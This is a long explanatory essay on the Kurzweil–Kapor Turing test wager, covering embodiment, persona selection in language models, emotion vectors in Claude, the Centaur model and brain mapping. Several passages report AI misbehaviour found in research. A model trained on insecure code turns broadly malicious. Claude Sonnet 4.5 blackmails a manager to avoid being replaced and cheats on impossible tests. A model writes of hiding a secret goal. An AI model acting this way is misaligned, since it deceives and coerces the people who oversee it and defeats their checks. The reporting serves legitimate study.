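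Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers whose result supports Kapor. The model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers can draw on much shared bodily experience, whereas a judge who asks a stranger about the wind will accept almost any sensible answer.

### Why short tests do not settle the wager

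In the five-minute games, judges split their time between two conversations, so each witness got about two and a half minutes. Under the wager's rules, each candidate gets two hours. The fifteen-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages. At that pace, a two-hour conversation would have about 176, enough for a judge to return to an earlier answer and find that the machine's account of its childhood is inconsistent. Kurzweil writes that most people couldn't keep up a totally convincing fictional history, and concludes that a machine will need more than ordinary human intelligence to pass.

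Nobody knows how much the extra time would help the judges. Among online workers, LLaMa with the persona prompt won 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the fifteen-minute ones, a drop that could be due to chance. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each.

The choice of judges may matter as much as the length of the test. Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary volunteers, who made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games. The wager's committee could instead choose people who know how language models go wrong. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours, and tests with expert judges or rewards for correct answers.

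Knowing the person might also help judges, although the evidence is thin. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitates one of the researchers, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Thirteen chose correctly, which is within the range of chance, but the conversations lasted ten minutes at most and kept to a set topic. Under the wager's rules, judges must not know the foils, so they would not have this help.

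Restricting conversation to text also favours the machine. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly. They may have noticed the lack of something that comes from having a body, or only an artificial voice.

### Testing tacit knowledge with word ratings

A conversation is a rough way to measure tacit knowledge, because a machine can change the subject. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured it more directly by comparing human and machine ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of the senses and by moving different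 parts of the body. "Soup", for example, should score high for taste and low for the feet.

The models' ratings were most similar to people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on motor features. Models that had also learned from images gave ratings closer to people's on features related to vision.

Kapor's argument predicts much of this pattern. Machines that learn from language match people less closely on features that depend more on having a body, and the match improves when the machine gets something like the missing sense. But Kurzweil could also cite the result about images, because it suggests that engineers can fill a gap by adding another kind of data. It is less clear what kind of data could fill the gap for movement as pictures do for sight. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of images, since models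 that learn from them may differ from the others in other ways.

The ratings fit Kapor's claims about emotion less well. The match was closest for features outside the senses and movement, which include how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. People often write about what they love and fear, so a machine can learn the emotional associations of words from text alone. They have much less reason to write that they lift a cup with their hands.

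Later work suggests that machines can pick up some of this missing knowledge quickly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that models performed substantially better after further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings. This shows that people, when asked, can put some of their tacit knowledge into a form a machine can learn from. It doesn't show that the knowledge was already in ordinary text, because the ratings came from people with bodies.

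### What text has and has not supplied

Kapor underestimated how far a machine could get by reading. He expected its ignorance to show most when a judge asked about the deepest human experiences, but in short conversations with ordinary judges, those questions are poor at exposing it. The clearest gap is in more mundane knowledge, such as which muscles people use for which actions. The climbing test is an exception, since climbers have written plenty about fear, though a newer model might do better.

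Text may supply so much partly because human language already reflects the world people use it in. *Language writ large* similarly suggests that some of the apparent depth of ChatGPT's answers comes from constraints inherent in language at scale. It also holds that ChatGPT has no sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words to the things they refer to through the senses and action. People also rely on language for many of their concepts. Ciaccio and Rinaldi explain in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025) that people can acquire a concept by seeing, tasting or grasping something, or from language alone. Someone blind from birth can learn a good deal about colour by listening to other people. But they can also connect what they learn to their body, appetites and childhood experiences, which a model trained only on text does not have.

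These experiments do little to test Kapor's claim that emotion shapes what people can think. Frightened people notice and remember different things, and they give up on plans they would otherwise have liked. A machine could describe this accurately without having anything inside it that works as fear does. Researchers have found emotion concepts inside language models, but a Turing test can't show what those concepts do.

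The experiments also do not settle whether a machine feels anything, as Kurzweil's distinction implies. If a machine passes under the wager's rules, Kapor will have to accept either that it has had some human experiences or that it can talk for two hours like someone who has, without having had any. The interview transcripts would look the same in both cases.

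## The argument that learning from human writing makes machines human-like

Kapor thought people would be able to tell a machine from a human because the machine had never lived a human life. A language model learns from the writing of people who have, and some researchers think this gives it much of a human psychology.

The argument starts from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. Suppose the network has to predict the next line of a landlord's letter to a tenant who is three months behind with the rent. The best guess depends on whether the landlord is angry, sorry for the tenant or nervous about a lawsuit. Keeping track of such things improves the network's predictions, so training reinforces it. After training on enough text, the network can imitate a vast range of people. Further training then picks out one character for it to play, the helpful assistant that users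 talk to.

People who hold this view claim a resemblance in behaviour and in some of the internal processes that produce it.

### How training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this argument in detail. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers. They call the characters that a network can imitate "personas", and these include fictional people and fictional robots as well as real people. Their account has four steps:

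1. Pretraining teaches the network many personas, some more probable than others in a given context.
2. Developers present each request as part of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network predicts what the Assistant would write. At first, the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative.
3. Developers then train the network on particular answers. Each answer makes the personas that would have given it more probable, and the others less so.
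4. A narrower range of Assistants remains, and the details of each conversation narrow it further. To predict what the system will do, people should ask what this character would do.

Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training included nothing about either. The third step explains this strange result, because someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious.

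Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose the Assistant might be any of three characters. After an example of insecure code, each character's new probability is its old probability times the chance that the character would write such code unasked, rescaled so that the three add up to 100 percent.

| Character | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability at the start | After one example | After two examples |
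|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 1% | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 20% | 9% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 23% | 63% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly change. Experimenters found much the same in real models. When they added such a request to the training examples, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly malicious.

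Real training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate these probabilities. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only updates these probabilities, because networks also form some new internal representations during later stages. Still, their account explains other odd results. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states.

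The account also explains some human-like behaviour in models that developers had no obvious reason to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

However, a machine that learns from human text can also take on a character that people invented and that no person has ever had. When experimenters started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was to make paperclips. Bostrom and others have used that example for years in writing about dangerous AI, and the model very likely picked it up there.

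### Mistakes that no character would make

Language models do some things that are hard to imagine any character doing. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its private reasoning, answered "No", then apologized and said the statement was true.

Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a scientist says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may not know the boiling point, in which case the mistake isn't evidence about the scientist's personality. Similarly, they think the network is trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. They predict that AI systems will have human-like intentions but won't always carry them out in human-like ways.

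This is plausible for counting letters, but it makes the theory hard to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour only shows that the network is a poor author, few observations could count against it. The authors name one that would: text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if a novelist used the numbers in a book to send coded messages.

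They also say that the theory may be incomplete. Under the theory, a model can still learn new abilities after pretraining, drop out of character, or play somewhat different Assistants in different conversations. A system that writes good essays but miscounts letters has a mix of abilities unlike a person's, whether the mistake belongs to the character or the author.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

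Behaviour alone can't show whether a model that writes like a frustrated person has anything inside it that works like frustration. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "spiteful". For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. Then they subtracted the average for all the emotions, along with patterns that also appeared in unemotional text. This left one pattern of activity, called a vector, for each emotion.

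The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active. The structure of the vectors also resembled human judgements of emotion. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings. The researchers weren't surprised, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might find the same structure.

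The stronger evidence comes from changing the vectors during a task, which the researchers call steering. In one scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an AI at a fictional company and learned from emails that a manager was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, while steering towards "calm" by the same amount lowered it to zero.

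The researchers also set programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent when they suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70 percent when they strengthened it. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

Emotions also affected what the model preferred. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a score similar to a chess rating. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. If two activities started with equal scores, the model would choose the one with the increase about 77 percent of the time.

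These results bear on Kapor's claim that feelings shape what people are able to think. Something in the model plays part of that role, because it changes the model's choices in roughly the way the corresponding emotion would change a person's. The parallel isn't exact. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering strongly towards anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as a threat.

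The emotion concepts also differ from human emotions in how long they last and whose they are. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors represented whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no good evidence of a lasting mood. The model could still activate the same concept again by drawing on earlier text. It also used the same vectors for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories, whereas for a person, being afraid is very different from knowing that someone else is afraid. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

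### Human errors that fade with training

If models learn to think from human writing, they might also learn people's characteristic mistakes. GPT-4 shared some of them, but other biases have disappeared as models improved.

For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023), Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested language models on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. As OpenAI's early models grew, they more often gave the tempting answer, as many people do. The later ChatGPT models mostly avoided it.

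Other biases are stronger in models than in people, or missing from people altogether. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and models. People tend to prefer doing nothing to taking an action that causes harm, even when acting would do more good, and the models had this bias more strongly. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they reversed their advice when the researchers reversed the question. The researchers compared models with and without chatbot training and traced both biases to that training rather than to pretraining.

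Although both studies used models that are now well behind the best, their results still show that a human-like error can be temporary. A model that imitates writers will copy their mistakes, but developers train models to give correct answers, so the resemblance will last only until someone has a reason to remove it.

### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Some researchers have instead trained a model to behave more like people, including by making the same kinds of mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote every experiment as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on that text, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The resulting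 model, Centaur, keeps Llama's original weights unchanged and adds new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

Centaur predicted each choice from the instructions and what the same participant had done so far. The researchers first tested it on a tenth of the participants, whose data they had held back from training. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, such as choosing between gambles. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

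The researchers then tried experiments that Centaur had not trained on. One was a familiar decision task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options with unknown rewards, whereas Centaur had trained only on versions with two options or more than three. They also tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The table shows the scores converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

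| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Llama came within a point of the cognitive models in the first two tests without any training on the experiments, which supports the idea that a network can learn something about how people choose from ordinary text. The logical reasoning result is much less impressive than the others. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment did too, giving each answer a 20 percent chance would predict people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

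Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur complete some experiments alone, responding to its own earlier choices. In a task about exploring two options, it averaged 54.1 points, while people averaged 52.8. In another, its simulated participants used a similar range of strategies to real ones. Centaur predicted people with 64 percent accuracy and an artificial player with 35 percent. The researchers also report that its internal activity became more useful for predicting human brain activity.

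### What Centaur's critics found

Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A model can predict what people do without explaining how they do it. Similarly, astronomers could for many centuries predict eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing what held the planets in their orbits.

A simulation can be useful without explaining anything. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold in the body. But a model that simulates people has to reproduce their behaviour reliably in new conditions, and he thinks Centaur doesn't yet do this.

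Centaur may not use the instructions at all. Neuroscience News reports that researchers replaced the description of a task with "Please choose option A". A person would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct for the original task. It may have relied on patterns in the answers. If a participant has pressed the left button ten times in a row, for instance, a program can guess the next press without knowing what the buttons do. Such patterns would not explain how well Centaur did when it completed experiments alone, although the researchers reported that for only three tasks.

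Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur shares the limits that shape human performance (Bowers 2025). Centaur had predicted people's results well on a short-term memory test in which they repeat lists of digits. When the researchers varied the length of the lists, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, while people usually manage about seven. People have to hold the digits in memory, but a language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it.

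Centaur could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which is impossible for a person because nerve signals take longer to travel from the eye to the hand. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur helped to predict people's response times, but they based the predictions on how uncertain it was about each choice, since people are slower when a choice is harder to predict. A model can be uncertain about the same choices as people without being slow for the same reasons.

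*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes inferring from similar behaviour that the underlying mechanisms are similar, and calls for examining the training data closely. Bowers's memory test shows why that inference is unsafe. Centaur had learned to reproduce the results of a human memory limit without having the limit itself, which became apparent only when someone asked for a longer list. Its predictions about new participants are still a success, but they are evidence only of similar behaviour within a certain range of tasks.

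### The character and the system that plays it

Shanahan, who wrote about the space of possible minds, accepts that a machine can behave like a human without concluding that it is human-like. With Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that people should think of a chatbot as playing a part. The character can have beliefs, wishes and a sense of humour, as Hamlet does, but the system that produces the character need not have any of them.

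They illustrate the difference with a game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object chooses one and answers questions about it. A language model can play without choosing anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Although the character seemed to have one object in mind, the network could still have produced any of several characters, each with its own object.

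This fits persona selection well, and Marks and colleagues cite the role-play paper as an earlier statement of the idea. They leave open whether anything besides the character, the Assistant, has goals. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. At the other, the network has no goals and works like a computer running a simulation in which only the Assistant wants anything. In both cases, only the character is human-like. They also consider a third possibility, that a second human-like character is playing the Assistant, as an actor would.

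Researchers can test whether human traits belong to the character or to the system by looking at what the network writes when it isn't playing the Assistant. Only the system's traits should remain. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued them as if they came from the middle of a computer file, and wrote no poem. A network would do much the same after pretraining alone.

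Another test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will get a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, about the probability of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the Assistant must plan how to poison a city's water. The network had to continue the user's words, so the Assistant did not control the result. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer. Before its later training, the same network typically gave each side a probability of about half.

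The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may have learned to write stories that end as the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits may also have leaked into the other characters it plays. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence for any one of these explanations. The coin test can't distinguish between them because the network and the Assistant favoured the same outcomes. Leakage would be a much less plausible explanation if a network reliably favoured something the Assistant dislikes, whichever character it was playing.

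## Whether the brain has served as the blueprint for AI

The networks that play these characters learned from text, but Kurzweil had expected engineers to find the software of intelligence mainly by studying the brain. In October 2011 he debated this in *Technology Review* with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves thought scientists would take far too long to understand the brain for a Singularity to happen in 2045.

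### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accept that machines may surpass people one day. But they argue that this will take smarter programs, because a faster computer only runs today's programs faster. They write that this software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

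The AI Impacts page *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) divides Allen's argument according to three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

He doubts the first because of what he and Greaves call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder. In an extract on The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, and the more they have to revise what they thought they knew. The brain is finite, so this must end eventually, but they didn't expect it to end soon. They add that big discoveries arrive irregularly and can't be scheduled.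 One of their examples is the discovery of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganize itself.

Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with a bird. A programmer with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. Allen thought AI research was far from building a mind from scratch and faced the same problem.

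AI Impacts finds too little support for Allen's argument to judge it. Allen offers no measure of progress in brain science or AI, and even if progress is slow and much work remains, that doesn't show the work will still be unfinished in a particular year.

### Kurzweil's reply

A week later Kurzweil answered in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had adapted. Allen had said that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, since nobody can predict where one particle of a gas will go, but the whole gas behaves very predictably. He argued that the overall trend likewise stays smooth even though individual research projects succeed or fail unpredictably.

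The comparison with a gas works better for computer prices than for neuroscience. A gas is predictable because the random movements of its enormous number of particles average out. Understanding the brain may depend on a small number of discoveries, some of which can't be made until others are, and a delay to one would not average out.

Kurzweil's main argument is about how much information the brain's design contains. He says the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes if every circuit were unique, but it comes from the genome, which is far smaller. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he calculates that the genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and compresses to about 50 million. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* reports that he assigns half of that to the brain and equates the resulting 25 million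 bytes with a million lines of code. His estimates vary. The 2001 essay gave a hundred million bytes for the brain, while Edge's *One Half an Argument* put the useful part of the whole genome at 23 million.

The exact figure hardly affects the argument. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, and Kurzweil counts about 100 trillion connections in the brain, or half a million for every bit. The genome can't specify each connection separately, so it must reuse the same instructions. He therefore expects scientists to work out the repeated designs without recording every detail. He says he wants to find methods that can speed up AI, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding it.

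In the Gizmodo article, the biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and rules for using them, and the brain develops through interactions between cells that scientists mostly don't understand. Skepticblog points out that Myers and Kurzweil do agree that nobody can work out how the brain functions by reading the genome.

Even if Kurzweil is right about the size of the design, a short design can produce something very hard to understand. Engineers can write the program for a large language model's network in a few hundred lines, yet the trained network is hard to explain.

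### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that by the century's third decade people would be able to map every relevant feature of every neuron and connection in a human brain and re-create them in computers. He thought nanobots could scan the brain from inside by around 2030. At the time, the most accessible method was to freeze a brain and examine it in very thin slices.

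He was roughly right about the slices. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals and cut it into sections, often tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

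Reverse engineering the brain is a much bigger task than Kurzweil expected. He thought a planned scan of a mouse brain, with a resolution just under 200 nanometres, was very close to what the task needed. Zanichelli and colleagues base their storage estimates on a resolution of 10 nanometres, which is about twenty times finer in each dimension and requires about 8,000 times as many measurements for the same piece of brain.

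The largest adult brain that researchers have mapped completely is a fruit fly's. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps its 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses (connections) between them. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS project, 2025) describes a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. This map has more connections than the fly's whole brain, but researchers have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The table compares both maps with Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each.

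| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Human brain has more neurons by a factor of | Human brain has more synapses by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system (1986) | about 300 | about 10,000 | 330 million | 10 billion |
| Fruit fly larva, brain (2023) | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | 33 million | 200 million |
| Adult fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 720,000 | 1.8 million |
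| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 830,000 | 190,000 |

Using Marr's figure of ten thousand connections per neuron would make the factors for synapses ten times larger. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about 0.00007 percent of the brain. They identified roughly 16,000 neurons in it and had fully proofread 104 of them.

Going from a map of the fly brain to one of the human brain takes between 19 and 20 doublings in the number of neurons. To finish by the end of 2030, researchers would have had to double the size of their largest map about every four months from October 2024. The actual pace depends on the starting point. From the worm map in 1986 to the fly map in 2024, the number of neurons doubled about every four years, which would put a complete human map after 2100. From a partial fly map in 2020, which had about 20,000 complete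 neurons, to the 2024 map, it doubled every seventeen months, which would put a complete human map in the early 2050s. Each trend rests on only two maps, but both put the human map decades later than the forecast.

Cost is another obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would cost $10 trillion. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress may reflect a shortage of people and money as well as the difficulty of the problem.

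### Whether the maps favour Allen or Kurzweil

The fly map shows that a small genome can specify a great deal of variety. Dorkenwald and colleagues report more than 8,400 cell types, or about 17 neurons per type on average, and a fly's genome is much smaller than ours. The human neocortex may be more repetitive than a fly's brain, but Kurzweil can't infer that from the size of the genome alone.

Other findings support him. Researchers compared the map with the earlier partial map of a different fly's brain and found that the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely matched. Much of the wiring is similar from fly to fly, so learning how one brain works should tell scientists about others. The maps matched less closely in the mushroom body, which flies use to learn about smells, and its main neurons vary a good deal between individuals.

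Allen's comparison with the bird has held up well. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years but still can't run a complete worm on a computer. Their models do reproduce some of its behaviour, and models of the fly's brain predict how circuits respond during feeding and grooming. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably work out what neurons do from how they connect. Electron microscope maps show little about the chemicals that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. Recording activity from living brains would help, but even in the worm, researchers have recorded only about half the neurons at once. Researchers recorded around 75,000 neurons in the MICrONS mouse while it watched images, then mapped the same tissue, but this combination is still extremely rare.

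Computing power is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for a human neuron was 200,000, not far below that range. One modern AI chip could do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, although the model would need several times that chip's memory. As with Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, the hardware is arriving well before anyone knows what to run on it.

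Reproducing a person's writing is different from emulating their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the person's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the person's brain would instead retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

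### What AI took from the study of brains and animals

Today's AI has taken several ideas from neuroscience and psychology, but engineers simplified each of them or combined it with something from elsewhere.

The artificial neuron is the oldest idea that AI took from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Units in modern networks still add up weighted inputs and apply a simple rule to the total, but most output a number instead of firing. Zanichelli and colleagues use a scale to rate how closely a model represents a brain. Typical artificial networks belong at the bottom of it for cell types, because they have only one kind of neuron, and for time, because they do not represent it.

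Convolution, a method for recognizing images, came from studies of vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene. Other cells respond to the same edge anywhere within a larger area. The computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so if it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. Nerve cells can't share weights like this, since each has its own connections.

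Reinforcement learning began with experiments on how rewards change animals' behaviour. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions:

error = reward received + reward now expected − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before juice worth 1 point. Before any learning, the juice is unexpected, so it produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the program has learned that the light predicts juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it fails to arrive, the error is −1. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s showed much the same pattern in neurons that release dopamine. These neurons fired in a burst for unexpected juice and, after learning, for the light instead. Their firing dipped when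 the juice didn't come. In this case an algorithm helped scientists understand the brain, not the other way round.

### What AI did not take from the brain

Networks learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. The calculation works backward from the output one layer at a time, using the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no way for a brain to send exact corrections back through matching connections. Some think brains do something roughly equivalent, but engineers adopted backpropagation because it works, without knowing whether brains use anything like it.

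The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, moved further from the brain. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. For each token, the network scores the relevance of the other tokens available to it, then averages information from them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. When it processes "it" in "Maria lent Tom her bike and he dented it", the network might give the most weight to "bike". Engineers call this attention, after the human ability, but the resemblance is loose. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and carried a limited memory forward, as a person does. One of the transformer's main advantages was that it could process a whole passage at once during training, which suited the chips available.

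AI has improved a great deal through larger networks, more data and more computing power. The graphics chips that made this possible came from the video game industry.

### The bitter lesson and the case for brain-inspired AI

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into a machine, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. One of his examples is chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 largely by searching huge numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. He thinks minds are too complicated for anyone to write down their contents, so researchers should build in only methods for finding things out, above all search and learning.

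Convolution illustrates his point. It gave networks a useful structure from the visual cortex, and they depended on it for years. But in 2020 researchers at Google showed that this structure was most useful when data were scarce. After training on enough pictures, a transformer with much less built-in structure for handling images could match or beat convolutional networks.

Anthony Zador, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that AI still needs neuroscience. They point out that language and abstract reasoning are recent additions to abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, such as moving through a changing world and coping with the unexpected. They propose an "embodied Turing test" of whether an artificial animal can match the skills of its living counterpart. For example, an artificial beaver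 might have to build a dam. They also want AI researchers to learn from the brain's efficiency. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a single top AI chip uses more than a thousand.

The two sides disagree more about whether data and computing will always be plentiful than about the past. The internet supplied trillions of words for language models to learn from, but there is no comparable record of what it feels like to pick up wet branches and wedge them into a dam. If companies can produce such data cheaply, with robots or simulations, Sutton's lesson should also apply to physical skills like the beaver's. If they can't, copying the built-in structure of animal brains may be the cheapest way to make up for the missing data. Zador and colleagues make a reasonable case for future research, but the recent success of language models is evidence for Sutton's view.

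### The route that worked

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil considered reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence. But today's AI came from another route described in the same essay, training large neural networks until they could read the world's literature. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil had already admitted that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

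If a machine passes Kurzweil's Turing test by 2029, it will therefore almost certainly be a network that learned from human writing, not one that copies the brain's design. Kurzweil could be right about the date even though his favourite reason for it was wrong. But he also used that reason to argue that machine minds would be human in kind, and passing the test by 2029 would not support that argument.

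Allen's premise also failed, since engineers built today's language models without first gaining a deep understanding of human cognition. Allen could reply that these systems don't yet match people at everything. But he expected building software from scratch to run into the complexity brake, and training largely avoided it because the engineers didn't have to understand what the network learned. The brake now affects researchers who try to explain trained networks.

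*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), a reply to Allen from the same month, argued that a singularity doesn't require understanding. Cannon was right that engineers could build capable systems without it, but he expected them to do so by scanning and modeling brains they didn't understand. Instead they trained networks on what people had written. If those networks work like brains in some respects, the likeness must come mostly from what they learned or from the problems they had to solve, rather than from anyone copying the brain.

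## Whether artificial networks and brains form the same internal representations

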